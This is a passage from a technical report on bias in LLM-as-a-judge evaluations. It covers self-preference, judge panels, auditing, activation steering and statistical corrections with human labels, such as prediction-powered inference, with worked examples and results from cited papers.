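A developer could have an unrelated model rewrite both answers before the judge sees them. This adds one model call per answer, and the rewriter may correct a mistake or introduce one. It will also make a clumsy answer read about as well as an elegant one. Losing that difference in style matters little if the question is whether a calculation is right, but it would spoil a comparison of two essays. Human raters can check a sample of originals and rewrites for changes in quality.

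A developer can also leave the text alone and change how the model processes it. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In activation steering, the developer changes these numbers while the model runs. A common method is to record the average activations for text that the model wrote and for text that it didn't, then subtract some multiple of the difference while the model is grading:

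new activations = old activations − strength × (average for own text − average for other text)

Ackerman and Panickssery have controlled whether a model recognises its own writing by changing its activations, a method called steering. Steering adds little computation to each judgment, but it requires access to the model's weights. A developer has that access for its own models, while most outsiders have it only for open-weight models.

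Steering that is too weak leaves the bias in place, while steering that is too strong may make the judge reject its own answers even when they are better. A test of steering should therefore include both pairs in which the judge's own answer is better and pairs in which it is worse. Steering against recognition also won't help much if the bias comes from something else, such as mistakes that the judge and candidate share.

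### Juries, and judges that step aside

A developer can also add judges. In an early proposal, *Replacing Judges with Juries*, several models from different families grade each answer and the evaluator combines their verdicts. This reduces the effect of any one judge's favouritism. In the example at the start of the report, a judge's 0.5-point bonus put a related candidate ahead of a slightly better rival. Adding four fair judges lowers the average bonus to 0.1, and the rival correctly comes first.

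Removing the related judge can create a new distortion. Suppose judges A, B and C each come from a developer with one candidate, and each judge skips its own developer's model. Judge A scores every candidate 0.4 points too high, while B and C are accurate. The candidates from B's and C's developers each get one lenient and one accurate score, so their averages are 0.2 too high. The candidate from A's developer gets two accurate scores, which puts it at a 0.2-point disadvantage even though no judge favours any candidate. An evaluator can prevent this by estimating each judge's leniency from other candidates that the whole panel has graded, then subtracting it from that judge's scores.

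Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, use a panel to correct its individual members. Their method adjusts Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player's rating changes after every game:

change in rating = K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one comparison counts. With K fixed at 32, a model that beats an equally rated rival gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. In UDA, a small neural network chooses K for each comparison and softens the result to a value between 0 and 1. One of its inputs is how similar each answer is to the one the judge would give. In an invented example, if the winner's answer closely resembles the judge's, the network might set K to 12 and count the win as 0.7, so the winner would gain only 12 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2.4 points.

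The network learns from the judges' verdicts without human labels. It is trained to adjust each judge's ratings toward the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

Zhang and colleagues trained it on verdicts from ten models that judged one another's answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. They then tested it on 100 new prompts with human ratings. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of a candidate's rating across the ten judges.

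| Method | Spread between judges | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo, average for a single judge | 194 | 0.65 |
| UDA, average for a single judge | 71 | 0.81 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |
| Plain average of all ten judges | (one shared rating) | 0.89 |

UDA also reduced self-preference. Without UDA, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the ratings they received from the other nine judges. With UDA, the range was 15% below to 4% above.

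Averaging the ten judges' verdicts beat UDA, as the last row of the table shows. A developer that already has ten verdicts on each answer should probably just average them. UDA could be useful when a developer can run ten judges for training but only one afterwards, though that judge must also write its own answer to every question. All of these correlations are rough, because each is based on only ten candidates.

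When the network's inputs did not include the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another more than ever but agreed with people less than they had at the start. Training judges to agree can therefore make them worse. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, UDA might reinforce it.

### A second model that checks the first

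A second model, the auditor, can read the first judge's reasoning and give the final verdict, instead of casting a separate vote. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the auditor should come from a different model family than the judge. They expected that it should, because related models are likely to miss the same errors.

The main experiment used multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue in the prompt. The cue was an irrelevant remark, the user's own opinion, or a claim that most people or leading experts preferred some option. Qwen2.5-72B answered first, and the auditor then saw the question and Qwen's reasoning and answer. The table shows the share of correct final answers, with 200 questions for each cue.

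| First model and auditor | Majority | Experts | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
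| Qwen2.5-72B, then Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, then Qwen2.5-72B | 83.5% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 72.5% |

An auditor from another family does not reliably improve accuracy. In 13 of the 20 results with such an auditor, accuracy was lower than with no audit, though some of these differences are small enough to be chance. A model's own resistance to the cue was also a poor guide to how well it audited. Kimi-K2.5 alone was right on 87.5% of the questions with the majority cue, but on only 40.0% as an auditor. Copying Qwen's answers would have given it a score of about 83%, so it must have replaced many right answers with wrong ones, unless its output was misread.

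The comparison between families is also confounded by model size, because the only chain within one family starts with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. A fair test would keep Qwen2.5-72B as the first judge and add an auditor of similar ability from the same family.

Wang and colleagues got their best results by choosing the auditor according to the cue, using GLM-5 when the cue was the user's opinion and GPT-4o for all other cues. On held-out questions, this gave 88.4% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% without an audit. But the evaluator has to know in advance which cue a prompt contains.

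Replacing the first judge can also work better than auditing it. In another test, models had to pick the answer that people preferred while the user stated an opinion. Qwen was right 25.5% of the time alone and 53.0% with GPT-4o as auditor. GPT-4o alone was right 58.5% of the time. An audit roughly doubles the response time.

None of these experiments measured self-preference, so they support auditing as a remedy for favouritism only by analogy. The auditor's verdict is final, so an auditor from the candidate's own developer could add a family preference that the first judge didn't have. The auditor should therefore be unrelated to the candidates, whether or not it is related to the first judge.

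### What does a "bias-bounded" score guarantee?

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, adjust the judge's scores rather than the judge itself. They repeatedly make an irrelevant change, such as new formatting, to one answer in a fixed set and measure how far the judge's scores typically move. They then pull all the scores towards a central value, add random noise and publish the result.

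The guarantee concerns how much the published scores would move if someone made another random change of the same kind:

chance that the scores move by more than τ ≤ δ

The movement is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the scores. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, for example, reformatting an answer has at most a 1% chance of moving the scores by more than 0.5. Feuer and colleagues tested formatting and one other bias, and they report this guarantee for four older judges on Arena-Hard. The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

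The guarantee requires the typical movement multiplied by √(2/δ) to be below τ. With these settings, √(2/0.01) is about 14.1, so the typical movement must be below 0.035 points. If reformatting typically moves a judge's scores by 0.35 points, the method has to shrink all the differences between scores about tenfold.

This shrinking produces the guarantee, not the noise. The theorem sets only an upper limit on the noise, so a developer could add almost none. But shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't change their order. Suppose a related candidate gets 7.5 because of a 0.5-point bonus, and a better rival gets 7.2. Shrinking the scores tenfold towards 7 gives 7.05 and 7.02, so the related candidate is still ahead.

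The guarantee also covers only the kinds of change that the developer measured and unknown kinds whose effect is no larger. A judge can favor related models by the same amount however their answers are formatted, so measuring the effect of formatting wouldn't detect this bias. To cover it, the developer would need to change which model wrote an answer without changing the answer's quality, which is the hard part of measuring the bias.

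Feuer and colleagues don't claim that the scores are accurate, and their guarantee applies only to the set of answers they tested. It also assumes a good estimate of how much the scores typically move, which a small sample of changes may understate. Bias-bounded evaluation could help a developer show that formatting barely affects the scores, but it wouldn't show that the judge is fair.

### Biases that the whole panel shares

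A second expert with the same bias adds nothing in the theory of advice, and averaging has a similar limit. Suppose each judge's bias towards a candidate has a part that all judges share and a part of its own, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 points. For a panel of k judges, the typical bias is:

√(0.3² + 0.4²/k)

This gives 0.50 points for one judge, 0.38 for three and 0.33 for ten. The figure never falls below 0.30, however many judges the developer adds. Three good judges from different developers are therefore probably worth the money, but adding seven more may not be.

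*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* contains some evidence of a shared bias. The models answered a questionnaire about their own behaviour. A panel of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated samples of the models' writing, and 151 people rated some of the same samples. No judge rated models from its own developer, so self-preference and family preference can't explain the results.

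One of the traits was responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. The models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the panel's ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Noise in the human ratings explains little of this gap, because correcting for unreliable measurement raises the 0.18 only to 0.26. Differences in length and formatting don't explain the correlation with the panel either. Perhaps training gives models from different companies a similar standard for a helpful assistant, which affects both their self-descriptions and their ratings of other models.

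This is only suggestive, because the difference between the two correlations is barely significant (p = 0.04) and responsiveness was just one of five traits. The panel's ratings of verbosity also had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Much of that gap reflects noise in the human ratings, since correcting for it raises the 0.44 to about 0.79.

Following Google's guidance would catch some of these problems. Lagonsin reports that it recommends scoring the same output several times, running at least two different models and comparing the judge with human experts. Large differences between repeated scores suggest an ambiguous rubric, and disagreement between models shows where to look more closely. But neither repeated scoring nor comparing models would reveal a bias that the models share.

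Comparing the judge's grades with experts' grades can reveal that it passes bad answers, if the developer uses a measure such as kappa instead of simple agreement. If 95 of 100 answers are acceptable, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but its kappa is zero because it never identifies a bad answer.

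## How far can human labels correct a biased judge?

A developer can use a few hundred human labels to estimate a judge's average bias, then subtract it from the judge's scores for thousands of other answers. This works even if nobody knows why the judge is biased.

### Measuring the gap on a random sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the method. The judge grades a large set of answers that people haven't labelled, and both the judge and people grade a small set. Then:

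corrected score = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + (human average − judge's average on the labelled answers)

In an invented example, a judge passes 80% of 2,000 unlabelled answers. On another 200 answers that people have labelled, the judge passes 78% and people pass 70%. Subtracting this 8-point difference from 80% gives a corrected pass rate of 72%.

Random error comes from both sets:

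variance = variance of the judge's verdicts / unlabelled answers + variance of (human − judge) / labelled answers

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, so the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the judge and people disagree on 10% of answers, the variance of the difference between their verdicts is 0.10 − 0.08² = 0.094. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is then √(0.16/2,000 + 0.094/200), or 2.3 points.

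| Method | Pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 0.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 70% | 3.2 points |
| Corrected, 10% disagreement | 72% | 2.3 points |
| Corrected, 20% disagreement | 72% | 3.2 points |

If the judge disagrees with people 10% of the time, the corrected score is about as accurate as a score from 380 human labels alone. At 20%, using the judge doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, because the differences between the judge's labels and the human labels vary almost as much as the human labels themselves.

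A later version, *PPI++* (2023), deals with this by weighting the judge's grades according to how well they predict the human labels. With 20% disagreement, the best estimate is about halfway between the corrected score and the human average, which gives 71% with a standard error of 2.9 points. The weighted version is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone.

The correction is unbiased if the labelled answers are a random sample. The judge's expected error is then the same on labelled and unlabelled answers, so subtracting the average error measured on the labelled answers from the judge's average score on the unlabelled ones gives, on average, the human score. This holds however biased the judge is, though a poor judge makes the result less precise. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

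A developer can easily break the condition, for example by labelling only the answers that look doubtful. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the judge must also be independent of the labelled data. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 200 labels, the gap will be smaller on those answers than on the rest, so the correction will be too small. The developer then needs fresh labels.

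### A separate correction for each candidate

Subtracting the 8-point gap measured on one model from every candidate's score leaves the judge's ranking unchanged, so any preference the judge has for its own model family remains.

The gap can differ between candidates even when the judge has the same error rates for all of them. The judge from the start of the report passes 30% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. It gives a candidate that is right 50% of the time a score of 60%, which is 10 points too high, but it scores one that is right 75% of the time correctly, because the wrong answers it passes offset the right ones it fails.

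*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a different correction that avoids this problem:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − share of wrong answers it passes) / (share of right answers it passes − share of wrong answers it passes)

For the weaker candidate, this gives (60 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 50%, the correct value. The same correction works for any candidate, as long as the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate for all candidates.

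Family preference violates that condition. In the earlier example of a judge that was more lenient with its own developer's model, the related model scored 66% and the rival 62%, but they were actually right 60% and 65% of the time. If the developer measures the judge's error rates on its own model and applies them to both, the corrected scores are 60% and 53%, which widens the related model's false lead from 4 points to 7.

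Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points ahead according to the benchmark's answer key. The table shows the estimates that different methods produced from the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
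|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made a wrong result much worse because the formula above divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, against 0.38 for Qwen's, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every mistake in the error rates.

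Only PPI++ identified the right winner, but it overestimated the lead. PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is poor, so it may have overestimated the lead because the labelled questions happened to favour Gemma.

A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Gemma 3 well behind, although both models come from Google. So the gap can differ between candidates for reasons other than family preference.

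Correcting each candidate's score separately takes many human labels. Suppose two candidates have true pass rates of 72% and 74%, and the judge disagrees with people on 10% of each candidate's answers. To estimate the difference with a margin of error of 2 points, a developer needs about 1,900 human labels per candidate, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Without the judge, the developer needs about 3,800 per candidate. Giving both candidates the same questions can reduce these numbers.

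### How many labels can a judge save?

The saving in human labels is smallest where developers most want it, on new models that may be better than the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how badly an uncorrected judge can rank such models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks candidates by comparing their answers with its own. Two candidates also get those 80 right, and of the other 20, the first gets 5 right and the second gets 15. The first candidate is right on 85 questions but scores 95, because it disagrees with the judge on only 5. The second is right on 95 but scores 85, because it disagrees on 15. The judge reverses the ranking because it marks a candidate wrong on every question that the candidate gets right and the judge gets wrong.

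Human labels can correct this, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much the judge then contributes. For any unbiased method:

variance with human labels alone / variance with the judge's help ≤ 1/(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones for that candidate. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the ratio is at most 2. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it grades.

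The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, a random sample of labelled answers, and a method that uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions. It also compares the judge's accuracy with the candidate's, which is a fair comparison of ability only if grading an answer is about as hard as writing one.

An invented example shows why the limit is so low. A candidate model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and three judges each grade 90 of its 100 answers correctly.

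| Wrong answers caught (of 10) | Right answers failed (of 90) | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 180 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

A judge that passes every answer saves no human labels. On the same set of answers, it agrees with human labels as often as a judge that catches every wrong answer but fails an equal number of right ones. A high agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a judge will save.

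The theorem doesn't cover the worked example at the start of this section, where the judge was right on 90% of answers and the candidate on 70%. The limit in that example is about 2.4.

In experiments, the savings were mostly smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, the best possible ratio stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the ratio came close to 2 for some candidates but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the ratio, but it was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The theorem also applies to newer models, because it depends only on how the judge compares with the candidate.

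A developer can save more when grading is easier than answering, as it may be for a proof that is hard to find but easy to check. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, the limit rises to 4. The method also helps more when a much stronger model grades a small, cheap one. It helps least when a developer's older model grades its newest one.

### Intervals that include the judge's errors

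An ordinary margin of error for a judge's score accounts only for which questions were sampled. In simulations for *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, intervals calculated this way almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few accuracy levels where the judge's errors cancelled out. A valid interval also has to account for the limited number of human labels used to correct the score.

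The same paper tested such intervals on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For six older models, the 95% intervals contained the win rate among human voters 95% to 99% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to tell similar models apart.

With this method, using a judge can be worse than using human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, it has to be correct at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat averaging the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges tested on the Chatbot Arena data was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

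Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags. If a judge flags 90% of real failures and 10% of acceptable answers, a limit of 5% real failures corresponds to 0.10 + (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.05 = 14% flagged answers. A judge's error rates may vary with the kind of answer, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that allows for this.

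Fiedler recommends that reports give the number of human labels, whether the candidates share a correction, and which sources of error the interval covers. They should also give Youden's J for each candidate, with an interval for the difference between candidates. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the difference wasn't statistically significant, yet a shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically equal. If these checks look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing whichever correction gives the best result, which would be another form of grader shopping.

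### When people disagree or are biased themselves

These corrections adjust the judge's score to match the human graders' scores, whether or not the humans are right. If the graders overrate confident answers, the corrected score will also be too high for those answers, and more labels of the same kind won't fix this.

Even careless mistakes in human labels don't fully average out. Like a judge's errors, they shrink the measured differences between candidates. If people give the wrong verdict on a random 10% of answers, those differences shrink by a fifth.

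A developer can treat cheap human graders, such as crowdworkers, like a biased judge and correct their labels with a random sample of expert labels. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies to these graders. If the crowdworkers' majority vote is less accurate than the candidate model, their labels add little to the experts'.

Disagreement among human raters is harder to handle, because there may be no single right verdict. In the dataset behind *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each model response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the responses. The LLM judge did worse where people disagreed more.

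If a developer drops the contested answers to get cleaner labels, the remaining answers are no longer a random sample. Suppose a judge overrates a candidate by 4 points on clear answers and by 16 on contested ones, and a third of the answers are contested. The judge overrates the candidate by 8 points on average, but a developer that labels only the clear answers will subtract 4.

One label on each of 600 answers gives a more accurate average pass rate than three labels on each of 200, because it covers more answers. But the two methods can measure different things. If 60% of experts would pass an answer, it counts as 0.6 on average with single labels and usually as 1 when the majority of three labels decides. The developer should therefore choose a method before seeing the results.

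Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that forcing raters to choose one option hides some of the ambiguity. A rater who thinks a comment could reasonably count as either toxic or not toxic may pick "not toxic" only because the form requires one answer, and a judge that picks "toxic" then appears to be wrong. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every option they find reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual selection method chose one that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for ambiguity. They warn that prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, because it treats each forced choice as the truth.

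Another option is to try to match the whole spread of human opinion. Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested this in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, using three language tasks for which many people had labelled each item. A panel of 32 LLM judges reproduced the spread of human labels only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. They estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, so a developer that cares about the range of opinion still needs several people to label each answer.

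Human labels can also pick up the judge's bias if people see its verdict first. For *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, annotators rechecked the cases where they had disagreed with the judge, this time seeing its label and reasoning, and accepted many of its labels. The paper rightly warns against treating this as independent agreement. Correcting the judge with such labels would shrink the measured gap between it and the annotators and leave part of its bias in the score. The annotators also didn't recheck any cases where they had agreed with the judge, so they couldn't uncover mistakes they shared with it. *Tiny Moves* (2026) used a safer procedure, in which raters had the same instructions as the judge but couldn't see its verdicts or one another's.
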